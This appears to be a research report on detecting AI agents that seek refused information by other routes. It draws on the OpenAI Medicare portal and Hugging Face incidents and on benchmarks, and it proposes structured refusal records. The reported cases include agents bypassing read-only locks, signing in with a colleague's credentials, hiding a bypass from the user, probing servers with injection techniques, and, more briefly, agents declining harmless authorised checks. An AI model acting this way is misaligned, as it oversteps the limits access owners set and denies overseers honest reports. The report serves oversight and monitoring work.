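# Monitoring AI agents for indirect attempts to obtain information they were refused

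## What can an agent do after it is refused information, and what can an overseer see?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a command shell or a database. An access refusal occurs when a system or a person declines to give the agent something it asked for. This is different from a chatbot turning down a user's request. After an access refusal, the agent may stop, ask someone for permission, or continue the task by means that the refusal leaves open. It may also try to get the same information by another route, which is called indirect information seeking. To detect this, an overseer has to reconstruct from the records of the run which of these things the agent did.

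OpenAI said, in remarks reported by IT Brief, that its earlier systems tended to stop when they met a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software safely) or some other limit, while a newer model kept trying and looked for ways past the sandbox. In one internal test, that model was told to report its results only in Slack, the workplace chat service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results to a public code repository, as the benchmark's public instructions asked entrants to do. Earlier models had failed at that part of the task and dropped it. The restriction was on sending information out, but the model showed the same kind of persistence as an agent that keeps seeking information it was refused.

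### A short run, step by step

Suppose that a firm asks an agent to compare what its five packaging suppliers charge. The record of the run might look like this (the example is invented):

| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Compare the unit prices of our five packaging suppliers and send me a table. |
| 2 | Tool call and result | Search the shared drive for price lists. Result: lists for suppliers A to D. |
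| 3 | Tool call and result | Open the contract with supplier E. Result: status 403, "Only the legal team may open contract files." |
| 4 | Reasoning | Only legal can open the contract. Finance holds the invoices, and totals divided by quantities give the unit price. |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Query the invoice database for supplier E. Result: status 504, the database took too long to answer. |
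| 6 | Tool call and result | Send the same query again. Result: 14 invoices. |
| 7 | Tool call and result | Divide each total by its quantity. Result: 0.38 euros per box. |
| 8 | Message to the user | A table with five prices and no note on where the fifth came from. |

A tool call is a request the agent makes to a piece of software. A trajectory is the ordered record of everything from the instruction to the closing message. Step 4 comes from the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do next. Not every operator logs this text. A monitor is a rule, a statistical test or an AI model that reads trajectories and raises alerts.

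A crude monitor that raises an alert whenever a success follows a failure would raise one at step 6. The retry itself is no reason for an alert, since the failure at step 5 was caused by a slow database and sending the query again was innocent. But the alert may still be right, depending on how far the refusal extends, which can't be determined from the 403 status code. If the legal team closed the contracts to keep prices confidential, the agent has just worked out the figure it was not allowed to have. If the team wanted to protect the liability clauses, and the agent has proper access to the invoices, nothing is wrong with step 6.

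In step 8, the user receives a correct table and cannot know that the legal team had closed the obvious source. Someone who checks only the table will find no fault in it. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that evaluations of agents should look at the pathways they take, not only at outcomes.

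### Five responses that look like failure

An agent's request for information can fail for at least five different reasons. On the web, the first clue to which one applies is the status code, a three-digit number that the server attaches to every reply.

| Response | What has happened | Usual sign | Access refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | The system will not release the information to this requester | 401 or 403 | Yes |
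| Policy refusal | A rule, or a person applying one, bars the disclosure | 403, or an ordinary reply that explains the rule in words | Yes |
| Rate limit | The requester has sent too many requests in a given period | 429 | No |
| Technical fault | Something broke or took too long | A code in the 500s | No |
| Information absent | Nothing exists at that address, or the dataset lacks the item | 404, or an empty result | No |

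Code 401 ("Unauthorized") means that the server has not received valid credentials. An agent whose operator has given it a password may sign in and try again. Code 403 ("Forbidden") means that the server understood the request but refuses to fulfil it, and presenting the same credentials again will normally change nothing. Code 404 ("Not Found") covers missing pages. Code 429 ("Too Many Requests") limits the pace of requests, and the response often includes how long to wait. An agent that waits complies with the limit. An agent that spreads its requests over ten accounts breaks a rule, but the rule concerns the volume of requests rather than their content.

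The codes are only a rough guide to whether information was refused. The HTTP standard allows a server to return 404 instead of 403 to hide that a page exists, so some information that a log shows as absent was actually withheld. An agent that takes such a 404 at face value and looks elsewhere has done nothing wrong. A code can also suggest a refusal when there was none. IsDown's *Elevated 401 errors for API endpoints* (2026), an automatically generated outage summary, describes 36 hours in April 2026 during which several OpenAI services intermittently returned 401 because of timeouts. Customers with valid credentials received the code meant for requests without them. A monitor that counted each of those replies as an access refusal, and each retry as an attempt to get round it, would have raised only false alarms.

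Many websites also have bot filters that return 403 to anything that looks like an automated browser, even for pages that any human visitor can read. Such a reply blocks the method of access, and may or may not mean that the information itself is off limits. For all these reasons, a monitor needs the text of the reply and some knowledge of the site as well as the status code.

### The agent's next moves, and who can see them

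Three sets of records help show what the agent does next, and they usually belong to different people. The developer or operator keeps the agent's log, called the trajectory. Tool logs come from the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, such as the database, the mail server, and the gateway through which the browser reaches the internet. The refusing site's logs belong to the access owner, the person or body entitled to grant or refuse the information.

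| Move after the refusal | In the agent's log | In tool logs | In the refusing site's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | A message that mentions the refusal | No further calls on the matter | One failed request, then nothing |
| Ask the access owner | A request for permission | An outgoing email or ticket | Nothing on the web server; the request sits in someone's inbox |
| Use an open alternative | A search, then a visit to a public source | Traffic to other sites | Nothing |
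| Reword the query | A run of similar queries | The full text of each query | The text, if it forms part of the web address; otherwise often only the fact of a request |
| Probe errors | Odd or malformed requests, perhaps with reasoning about the replies | Complete requests and replies | A burst of failures |
| Switch tool | A new tool soon after the refusal | Entries in two logs that somebody has to join | A request of a different form, or nothing |
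| Ask a third party | A message to a colleague or to another agent | The message, in the mail or chat system | Nothing |

An agent that stops, asks the access owner or turns to a public source is ordinarily respecting the refusal. Other moves, such as rewording a query or switching tools, are harder to classify. An agent might reword a query because it misspelled a name, or switch tools because its browser crashed, but it can also use these moves to get the information it was refused. Most of a monitor's effort therefore goes into assessing them.

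The access owner has the most at stake but sees the least. A web server typically records the time of each request, the sender's network address, the page and the status code. It doesn't record the agent's instructions, its reasoning or what it asked anyone else. The operator sees far more, but even a trajectory is incomplete. If the agent writes and runs a small program that sends three hundred requests, the trajectory may show this as a single step, and only the gateway will have recorded each request. The operator also usually doesn't know what the access owner meant to forbid.

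### The Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

On 18 June 2026 (early on the 19th in Australia), an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The government agency Services Australia runs this web portal, which provides aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to find information online about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from a different body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and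 then went to the Medicare portal.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in New York in late September. Cyprus Mail quoted him as saying that the agent was told "no" when it was blocked, but "didn't accept no for an answer". According to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal*, he also said that after repeated blocks the agent tried "alternate ways" to the data, reached public and non-public files, and wrote files to the internal server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. Both men played down the harm. The portal held no individual claims or medical histories, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

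OpenAI admitted the access but was less specific about how it happened. In its first statement, the company said that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". It said the models had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. A few days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to".

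By then, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) had offered a competing account, based on archived copies of the portal's code. For more than ten years the portal had required no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but it also switched on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically. A script that the site published to every visitor sent anyone using the statistics project on the live server to an address ending in "guest", which needs no credentials, and everyone else to an address ending in "do". The script would have sent an agent querying Medicare statistics to the guest address, so on this reading the agent may not have needed a workaround.

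The archive also suggests ordinary explanations for two of Albanese's more alarming details. The same script listed the server's internal paths, so the "internal file names" may already have been public. Since at least 2018, the portal had saved a small image in a temporary folder each time somebody requested a chart, which could account for the files "written" to the server. Martin quotes a former chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said it was still unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense.

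OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September does not fit this mild version well. In the email, which ABC News later obtained and Information Age quotes, OpenAI's security team wrote that a model had got the server to "carry out instructions" sent through the portal's public reporting page, and that it had needed neither a password nor an account of its own. The model had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The absence of a password is consistent with Martin's open guest address, but the test file does not look much like a chart image. Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that a vulnerability existed. The most likely explanation is probably that access was open and that the agent, once inside, did things no ordinary visitor does. However, that judgement relies heavily on OpenAI's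 summary of its own logs, which neither OpenAI nor the government had released when Martin wrote.

Evidence from other websites lends some support to the same conclusion. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public scanning records to trace groups of agents that it linked to OpenAI. In May and June, these agents probed several sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, while working on routine data retrieval tasks. Martin lists their techniques: SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field), path traversal (altering a file address to reach files outside the public folder) and command injection (getting a server to run instructions that a visitor supplies). OpenAI replied that much of the activity overlapped with cases already under investigation. Agents of this kind did attack websites in that period, but this does not establish whether this one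 needed to attack the Medicare portal.

Suppose the disputed log showed only that a request to the "do" address failed and the next request, to the "guest" address, returned data. That log would fit Albanese's description of an agent that met a block and found a way around it, and equally well Martin's description of an agent that went to the address the site's own code gives to visitors. To choose between them, an overseer would need the full text of the requests, because asking for a table and sending the server a command can produce the same status code. The portal's code from that day would also matter, as would the agent's reasoning trace, if OpenAI kept one.

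It is also unclear what the "blocks" were. Martin asked OpenAI, which had nothing to add to its earlier statement. They could have been 401 errors from the new login page, error messages in reply to malformed queries, or the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Only some of these would be an access refusal by Services Australia. If the refusal came from the Institute, someone would have to argue that it also covered a portal that another agency ran for public use.

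### Who noticed, and when

Services Australia did not notice the access when it happened. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, though he also called it "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI could have known about the breach from the first day, but took nearly eight weeks to discover it. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that the security team had written the incident up by 12 August, Australian time. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, part of a search for misbehaving agents that it began after its agents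 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By October the company was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on that search.

Another month passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", and Kwon later said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tip-offs at 2.42am on 10 September, and Services Australia's staff found the message about 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for any unplanned interaction with the internet. He said this had allowed the company to report a further case of improper access to the state government of New South Wales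 within 48 hours.

In September Marles described the agents' contacts with three of the other websites, including those of the Institute of Health and Welfare and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, as "entirely normal". OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

The official follow-up has dealt mostly with law and reporting. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that on 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid government review. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a new regulator will be able to penalise them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* puts the number of recommendations at 18 and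 states that the agent broke no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is a rather weak reason. Parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. They show who knew about the breach and when much more clearly than they show what the agent sent to the server.

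## What exactly does a refusal forbid?

Even a complete log of the Medicare run would not settle whether one agency's refusal covered another agency's portal. A log shows what an agent did after a refusal, but whether the agent broke a rule depends on the refusal's scope, meaning the later requests, routes and inferences that it also forbids. Usually nobody has written that scope down. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He expects many organisations to check their agents against a vague, unwritten idea of good behaviour.

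Two widely used coding agents show how much the wording of a rule about refusals can matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an automated check that blocks risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". OpenAI's Codex has a separate reviewer model that rules on actions outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a denial the agent is instructed not to pursue the "same outcome via workaround, indirect execution, or policy circumvention". It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it has to stop and ask the user. Anthropic presumably has safe routes in mind too, but a monitor that sees only a block followed by a second attempt would classify the second attempt as normal under Anthropic's sentence and suspicious under OpenAI's.

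The wording of a refusal also affects what some agents do. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an auditor model continue real coding sessions so that the agent under test needed to edit a file but got a read-only error. They tested whether the agent would bypass the lock. When they added an explicit prohibition to the project's instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the lock, while Kimi K3 continued. The test concerned writing to a file rather than reading one, but it suggests that two of the three models had not treated the error alone as a prohibition.

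### Four readings of one refusal

Take an invented case. A manager asks an agent what it would cost to move an engineer, Ana, to her team. The agent tries to open the company's payroll file and the server replies "Access denied". The agent then does six things:

- It sends the same request again.
- It opens a copy of the file that a reporting tool saved last month.
- It looks up the salary band for Ana's grade on the company's public jobs page.
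- It computes Ana's salary from department averages that it may see.
- It asks a colleague with access to paste Ana's row into a chat.
- It writes to the payroll office, explains the task and asks for the figure.

On the request-only reading, the refusal applies to a single request, and the next request is judged anew. This reading fits a case where the server refused because someone else had the file open. The route reading forbids the agent from getting the file from that server, however it words the request. The resource reading forbids getting any copy of the file, wherever it is stored and whoever fetches it. The fact reading forbids learning Ana's salary, even by inferring it from permitted data.

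| Action after the refusal | Request only | Route | Resource | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same request again | Open | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Open the saved copy | Open | Open | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Read the published salary band | Open | Open | Open | Open, unless the band is a single figure |
| Compute the salary from permitted averages | Open | Open | Open | Forbidden |
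| Ask a colleague for the row | Open | Open | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ask the payroll office | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Calling something "open" means only that this refusal does not forbid it. Another rule might, such as a company ban on putting salaries in chat messages.

Arora also told The Indian Express that, in the Medicare case, a denial followed by an attempt from another direction should have raised an alarm. Five of the six actions fit that description, and two of those five are innocent under almost any reading. The pattern is a good reason to review a run, but it doesn't establish whether the agent did anything wrong.

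Software often blocks only one route to a resource when the people who configured it meant to put the resource itself off limits. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) checked which of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file, three coding agents could bring about in various modes. OpenCode's planning mode bars the main agent from the ordinary file editor but leaves it the command shell, and OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in this mode as in its normal building mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode also removes the shell, and Gemini CLI could bring about only 76 outcomes in it. An agent that edits a file through the shell in OpenCode's planning mode has therefore met no technical barrier, but the person who chose that mode may well have thought they had forbidden editing.

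A monitor that applied the route reading mechanically would have a different problem, because agents often retry blocked actions. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in locked-down environments. Under one set of restrictions, a third of the trials had at least one blocked action. Trials that hit the block on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 denials each, compared with 1.4 for actions that needed higher privileges. If the monitor counted every repeat as a breach, retries against the network block would far outnumber everything else it flagged.

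### What a refusal record should contain

The table is usable only once someone specifies which column applies. A refusal record, a structured log entry written when the refusal occurs, can specify this with eight fields. The middle column below describes a strict refusal in the payroll case, and the right-hand column changes one field at a time.

| Field | Entry in the payroll case | A different entry, and the verdict it changes |
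|---|---|---|
| Object | The salary of any individual engineer | "The payroll file": computing Ana's salary becomes open |
| Requester | The manager and anyone acting for her | "The agent's account": the manager, if she has clearance, may send the request again herself |
| Purpose | Any use outside payroll | "Publication outside the company": opening the saved copy for an internal estimate becomes open |
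| Reason | Salaries are confidential | "The file contains unchecked figures": computing the salary from checked averages becomes open |
| Authority | The payroll office | "IT, which only runs the server": asking a colleague who may share the data becomes open |
| Duration | Until payroll lifts it | "Until 30 November": sending the request again on 1 December becomes open |
| Permitted alternatives | Published bands; averages, for department totals only | "Averages, for any internal estimate": computing the salary becomes open |
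| Who may lift it | The head of payroll | "Only Ana": a figure from the payroll office is forbidden until she agrees |

A careless system is most likely to get the object field wrong, because the refused request poorly describes what the access owner wanted to protect. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that used deny rules to keep a coding agent away from part of its code. The rules checked the text of whole commands. In 54 of 64 denials over seven weeks, the agent had chained several commands on one line and only one of them contained a guarded term, but the system refused the entire line. A monitor that copied the refused line into the object field would then treat the harmless commands on it, such as a directory listing, as forbidden. The monitor should instead take the object from the rule that triggered the refusal.

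A refusal's duration matters because agents can keep using earlier work, memories and permissions after the rules change. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 security failures that followed a change in what agents were allowed to do. In 29.9 percent, the agent continued an earlier job or transaction, or kept using an earlier memory, after the change. In another 19.4 percent, it kept using a permission that had been withdrawn. An agent that read the payroll file in the morning, before the office closed access to it, still has the salaries in its working memory in the afternoon. The record should state whether the refusal also covers information the agent already has.

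OpenAI's Auto-review already supplies several of these fields. Its denials include the reviewer's reason, roughly describe the permitted alternatives, and name the user as the person to ask. A user can override a denial only by approving one exact action for one retry, and the reviewer may still refuse if policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Codex also reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action was unsafe. However, the system reviews proposed actions of every kind, so "same outcome" would still need interpreting in the payroll case, where it could mean having the file or knowing what Ana earns.

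### Stating scope as appropriate flow

A record that names a file or a fact is still inadequate when some people may have the information and others may not. For example, it is appropriate for Ana, her current manager and the payroll office to know her salary. Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in office work, lists five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is passed on, such as "in confidence" or "with her consent".

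In the payroll case, the accepted flow might be that the payroll office (sender) gives the salary (type) of Ana (subject) to her current manager (recipient), in confidence and for the yearly pay review (transmission principle). The agent works for a different manager and has a different purpose, so the saved copy and the colleague's message both deliver the salary to the wrong recipient under the wrong principle, whichever file the number came from. The published pay band describes a grade rather than Ana. A request to the payroll office lets the rightful sender decide.

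The computed salary fits less well, because nobody sends it and the agent calculates it from averages it received properly. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses inference by examining the evidence the agent collects. Each of its 1,182 invented tasks had a minimum scope, fixed in advance and limited to items the agent needed to complete the task correctly. Fetching a customer's itemised purchases was a violation if the task did not need them and they pointed to a pregnancy. Ten agents collected personal data outside the scope in 6.8 to 52 percent of cases, though the models all date from 2025 or earlier. In the payroll case, this method would catch the agent only if it did not need the averages. If it needed them for the department total, they would be in scope and the inference would go unnoticed.

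Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, write the theory out as a contract for each task. The contract lists each protected item's subject, type, description and value, and the people who must not receive it. The team kept an item only if a language model called the disclosure inappropriate when answering as someone strict, as someone moderate and as someone relaxed about privacy. The team then checked the contract against the text of the relevant privacy law or policy. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, included the candidate's background check, which the recruiter could see but the manager had no reason to receive.

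Over 936 tasks, the twelve agents leaked at least one protected item in 32.5 to 94.4 percent of single runs. Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the team kept only tasks on which a different agent had already leaked. The agents also never saw the contracts. The differences between types of information are more useful here. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 percent of the credit-card details but 84.7 percent of the personal preferences. They seem to protect information that looks sensitive in any context but miss information that is sensitive only in some. If so, an access owner who refuses booking details or preferences needs to spell out the scope more than one who refuses card numbers.

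In both benchmarks, the agent gets the material when it asks for it, so the results concern agents that have to guess at a boundary. Neither test shows how agents behave after someone has refused them and stated the scope in these terms. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) checks the agent earlier, after it has a plan but before it acts, which is also when a record of the refusal would help the agent most.

### Should the scope be broad or narrow?

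The argument for a broad scope is that the same information is often stored in more than one place. If the payroll office wants to keep salaries confidential, blocking access to one server does not protect them once a reporting tool has saved the file elsewhere. Evaluators tend to favor a broad scope. Lim and Neo's judge model counted any action meant to make the locked file writable, or to write it "by another route", as an attempt to get around the lock. The problem of multiple copies also appears in one group of *PrivacyPeek* cases, where the user asks for a report in one format and a file of the same name in another format contains private details that the task does not need.

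But a broad scope can cover information that the access owner has no right to withhold. The company publishes its salary bands, and a refusal from the payroll office does not make them secret again. If the refusal covered "anything about engineers' pay", a monitor would raise an alert when the agent read a job advertisement. Broad prohibitions are also harder for agents to follow, because an agent can tell when it is about to contact the payroll server but may not recognise that a calculation on permitted figures will single out one person until it has done it.

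Some evidence suggests that agents cope well with a refusal they can understand. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the denials inside OpenAI. In the company's illustration, the reviewer denied seven of 10,000 actions; four of those runs continued by a safer path and three stopped to ask. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, built a small service that refused a request with a 403 and put an older address next to it, with a note saying not to use it. Naming the address left agents little to interpret. Across this and two other boundaries, agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 steps, and all five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The rate is rough because Dhuri worked alone with 15 runs per condition.

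General rules leave more room for interpretation. Dhuri also gave the agents a one-page rules file in which two rules conflicted on his tasks. Three agents followed the task and one followed the rule. Agents can also disobey a written rule. Adding *PrivacyPeek*'s privacy instruction to the prompts of five agents cut out-of-scope collection by 4 to 13 percentage points, but more than half of it remained. A written scope is still useful when the agent ignores it, because it gives the monitor something definite to compare the agent's actions with.

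For confidential information, the resource reading is probably the best default. It covers obvious substitutes such as the saved copy and the colleague's message, and an agent can usually recognise a copy of a file it could not open. The fact reading should apply only where the access owner names the fact and lists the sources that stay open. Without that list, the fact reading forbids too much, and nobody can know its extent in advance.

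### Who sets the scope, and what if nobody has?

The refusing site, the agent's operator and the user may want different things. A workable rule is that any of them may tighten the restriction, but only the access owner, or someone with authority over that owner, may loosen it. The payroll office decides who can get salary information from its records. The operator can forbid its agents to infer salaries, even if the payroll office has never considered the question. The manager can tell the agent not to look into Ana's pay, but she can't authorise it to open a file that is closed to her. The access owner's authority covers only the information it holds, and doesn't extend to the same fact in someone else's public records.

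The agent should not set the scope of a refusal it receives. *PrivacyPeek* recommends that the workflow's owner set it with a data steward, a privacy reviewer or a domain expert. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, offers several ways to handle a denial. In one, the agent asks the user to grant the missing permission, which is reasonable where the user owns the data. In a looser mode, called YOLO, the agent can add permissions for itself, so a refusal does not stop it. *AC4A* acknowledges that this mode gives no security beyond a log of the added permissions.

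Most refusals will specify none of this. A bare 403 identifies an address and perhaps an account, and the fields it leaves blank should not be read as permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built their test environment on the principle that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. They also had to write down the forbidden actions for each of 286 tasks before anyone could score a run. Agents went beyond their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0 percent when the agent consulted the person it worked for before completing the task, and 21.6 percent when it did not. This is only a correlation, and agents may consult more on tasks where the risk is obvious, but it gives some support to asking.

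A monitor facing a silent refusal should first check the text of the reply, any confidentiality label on the file and the operator's policy for the missing fields. If these don't settle the scope, it can check the agent's next action against all four readings. Reading the salary band and writing to the payroll office need no alert. One repeated request needs a log entry at most. If the agent opens the saved copy or asks the colleague for the row, and the content looks confidential, a person should review the run. Only the fact reading forbids computing the salary, so in that case the monitor should mark the scope as unknown and have the operator ask the payroll office.

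The office's answer then goes into the refusal record, where it also settles the next case. If the access owner is an outside website that never replies, the operator has to choose a scope for its own agents, which should be cautious for personal data. Until someone has decided, the run should not count as a violation in any statistics. Lim and Neo's judge similarly attached a "tough call" flag to verdicts close to the boundary.

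## When is it legitimate to keep looking after a refusal?

If nobody has said what a refusal covers, an overseer has to decide how much to infer from the agent's continued search alone. Specialists disagree about this, and both sides have good arguments.

### Red flag or ordinary diligence?

Chetan Arora, a specialist at Monash University, takes the stricter view. Speaking to The Indian Express about the Medicare case in October 2026, he said that a monitor should treat any new attempt by another route after a denial as a red flag. The rule is simple to apply because it depends only on the order of events, not on what the agent intended. It also addresses a weakness Arora sees in current monitors, which tend to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. In such cases, the denial may be the only evidence of a boundary in the log.

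Agents can also describe a breach as routine maintenance. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra found that a file it wanted to edit was read-only and said it would restore write permission. The system refused that too. Terra then correctly identified a flag that deliberately protected the file, removed it, and worked for another sixty messages without telling the user. Someone reading only Terra's commentary would have thought it was making a routine repair. A monitor that followed Arora's rule would have raised an alert at the second attempt.

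OpenAI dismissed such signals before the Hugging Face break-in. According to its August 2026 technical report on the incident, a security tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's research network on 27 June. Staff traced the scanning to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that the test need not stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

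In the same report, however, OpenAI considers long persistence crucial for complex problems and writes that finding shortcuts can be "the desired behavior for intelligent agents", which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. The remark is about which runs a developer should reward, but a monitor has to draw the same boundary. *AC4A* describes access denials as "expected during normal operation". An operator who follows good security practice gives an agent narrow permissions, so the agent will meet many denials.

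*Permission Denied* shows that agents often have a legitimate way around a block. Under its strictest policy, the benchmark's reference solution stopped working for 39 of 89 coding tasks, but for 32 of those the team found another solution that complied with the policy. For example, the policy blocked the usual archive of packages for the programming language R, but an approved archive had the same packages. The agents received a 403 error with no explanation from the blocked site, so an agent that stopped there would have failed a task it was allowed to finish.

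Arora's and OpenAI's views are compatible because Arora is discussing when to check an agent's behavior, while OpenAI is discussing what behavior to reward. Arora's red flag can start a check, which then has to establish whether the agent's persistence was legitimate, meaning that it continued the task by means the refusal left open.

### Six innocent patterns

A second attempt can look suspicious even when the first failed because of a technical fault and nobody refused it. After a fault, an innocent agent sends the same request to the same place under the same account, usually a few times with pauses. If the request, the place or the account changes, the fault alone doesn't explain the new attempt.

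An agent that hits a rate limit should wait as long as the server specifies and then resume. Many agents have not done so. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated rate limits for four agent systems running on GPT-5, a model now several generations old. They classified 44 of 72 runs as getting around the block on remote access. The software around the model made a large difference. They counted 2 such runs out of 18 for OpenAI's Codex and 17 out of 18 for a research system called HAL Generalist Agent.

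A server that cannot understand a request usually returns code 400 ("Bad Request"). The agent may then correct a date format or a misspelled field name and resend the request, as long as it still asks for the same thing. However, an illegitimate request can also receive a 400. According to OpenAI's timeline, this happened on 6 July to three attempts to reach outside websites through an internal package server, which the agents should not have been trying to do.

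After a real refusal, an agent can turn to a source that the task allows. In one of *AC4A*'s settings, the agent suggests a route that avoids the closed resource or asks the user how to proceed. *APPA* (2026) is a system that controls where an agent's data may flow. When it refuses a step, it lists every route that the current policy leaves reachable, and the agent or a person with authority chooses one or none. A monitor can then check the agent's next step against that list.

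Asking for access is legitimate if the agent asks someone who can grant it, is honest about who is asking, and waits for the answer. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents submitted access requests for two restricted datasets on Hugging Face, which by itself is what an overseer would want. But about an hour earlier, agents had written files to Hugging Face with a stranger's access token, so an overseer can't tell whether the requests were legitimate without knowing whose account sent them.

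Agents seem willing to check their authority when checking is easy. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents that lost their authority partway through a task because the resource had changed owners. When a GPT model had a tool for looking up the current status, it used the tool in 34 of 36 runs, and the number of runs it completed without authority fell from 25 to 2.

If no permitted route exists, the agent should stop and report the failure, and it may need an explicit instruction to do so. In *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (2026) gave coding agents bugs to fix in read-only files. Two Claude models bypassed the lock in every run, even when told not to edit read-only files. Many agents interpreted this instruction as forbidding changes to the file's permissions but allowing other workarounds. When the bug was in a locked file, only an explicit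 instruction to stop and report brought the rate of workarounds to zero.

An agent can also stop too readily. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice barring them. Claude Code agents declined even when the prompt included a claim that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more weight than the prompt. Declining was defensible because the agents could not verify the claim, but if it was true, they denied the owner harmless information.

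### Four pairs of runs

The innocent patterns and their illegitimate counterparts can produce almost identical logs. Suppose a housing charity asks an agent how many evictions each district of a city had last year. The agent tries the court's case database, and the server returns 403 with the text "Individual case records are open to registered researchers only." Each row below continues this run in two ways that make the same calls up to the last step.

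| What separates the runs | Calls that both runs share | Legitimate last step | Illegitimate last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of the new source | Search the web for eviction figures | Download a table from the court's open-data page | Download a leaked copy of the database from a file-sharing site |
| Credentials | Search the charity's shared drive for a login | Sign in with the research account that the charity obtained for this project | Sign in with a volunteer's personal login, left in an old script |
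| Information sought | Open the court's public statistics tool | Ask for the number of evictions by district | Ask for the number of evictions by home address |
| Privilege | Query the statistics tool, which returns 503, a temporary fault | Query the court's other public tool | Use a maintenance interface that skips the access checks |

In the top row, both agents find eviction data on the web, and the two files might contain the same figures. The court has the right to publish figures about its own cases, but whoever uploaded the leaked copy does not.

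The credentials row resembles a scenario that Lim and Neo gave to three coding models. A server rejected the agent's login, but a nearby file contained a colleague's valid one. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that "switching accounts might be risky", switched anyway, and submitted the work in the colleague's name. When the user objected and asked the agent to close the submission, it did so using the colleague's account again.

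In the information row, the agent uses an open tool, needs no login and gains no privileges. Only the text of the query distinguishes an agent looking up the totals the charity asked for from one trying to find out which households lost their homes, the information the court meant to protect.

The privilege row is based on a case in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). An agent called a standard university enrolment tool and got a 503 (service unavailable) error. Two other standard tools were available, but the agent moved straight to an administrative interface that bypasses all the university's enrolment rules. Nobody had refused it anything, so a monitor that only checks what happens after access refusals would have missed the switch.

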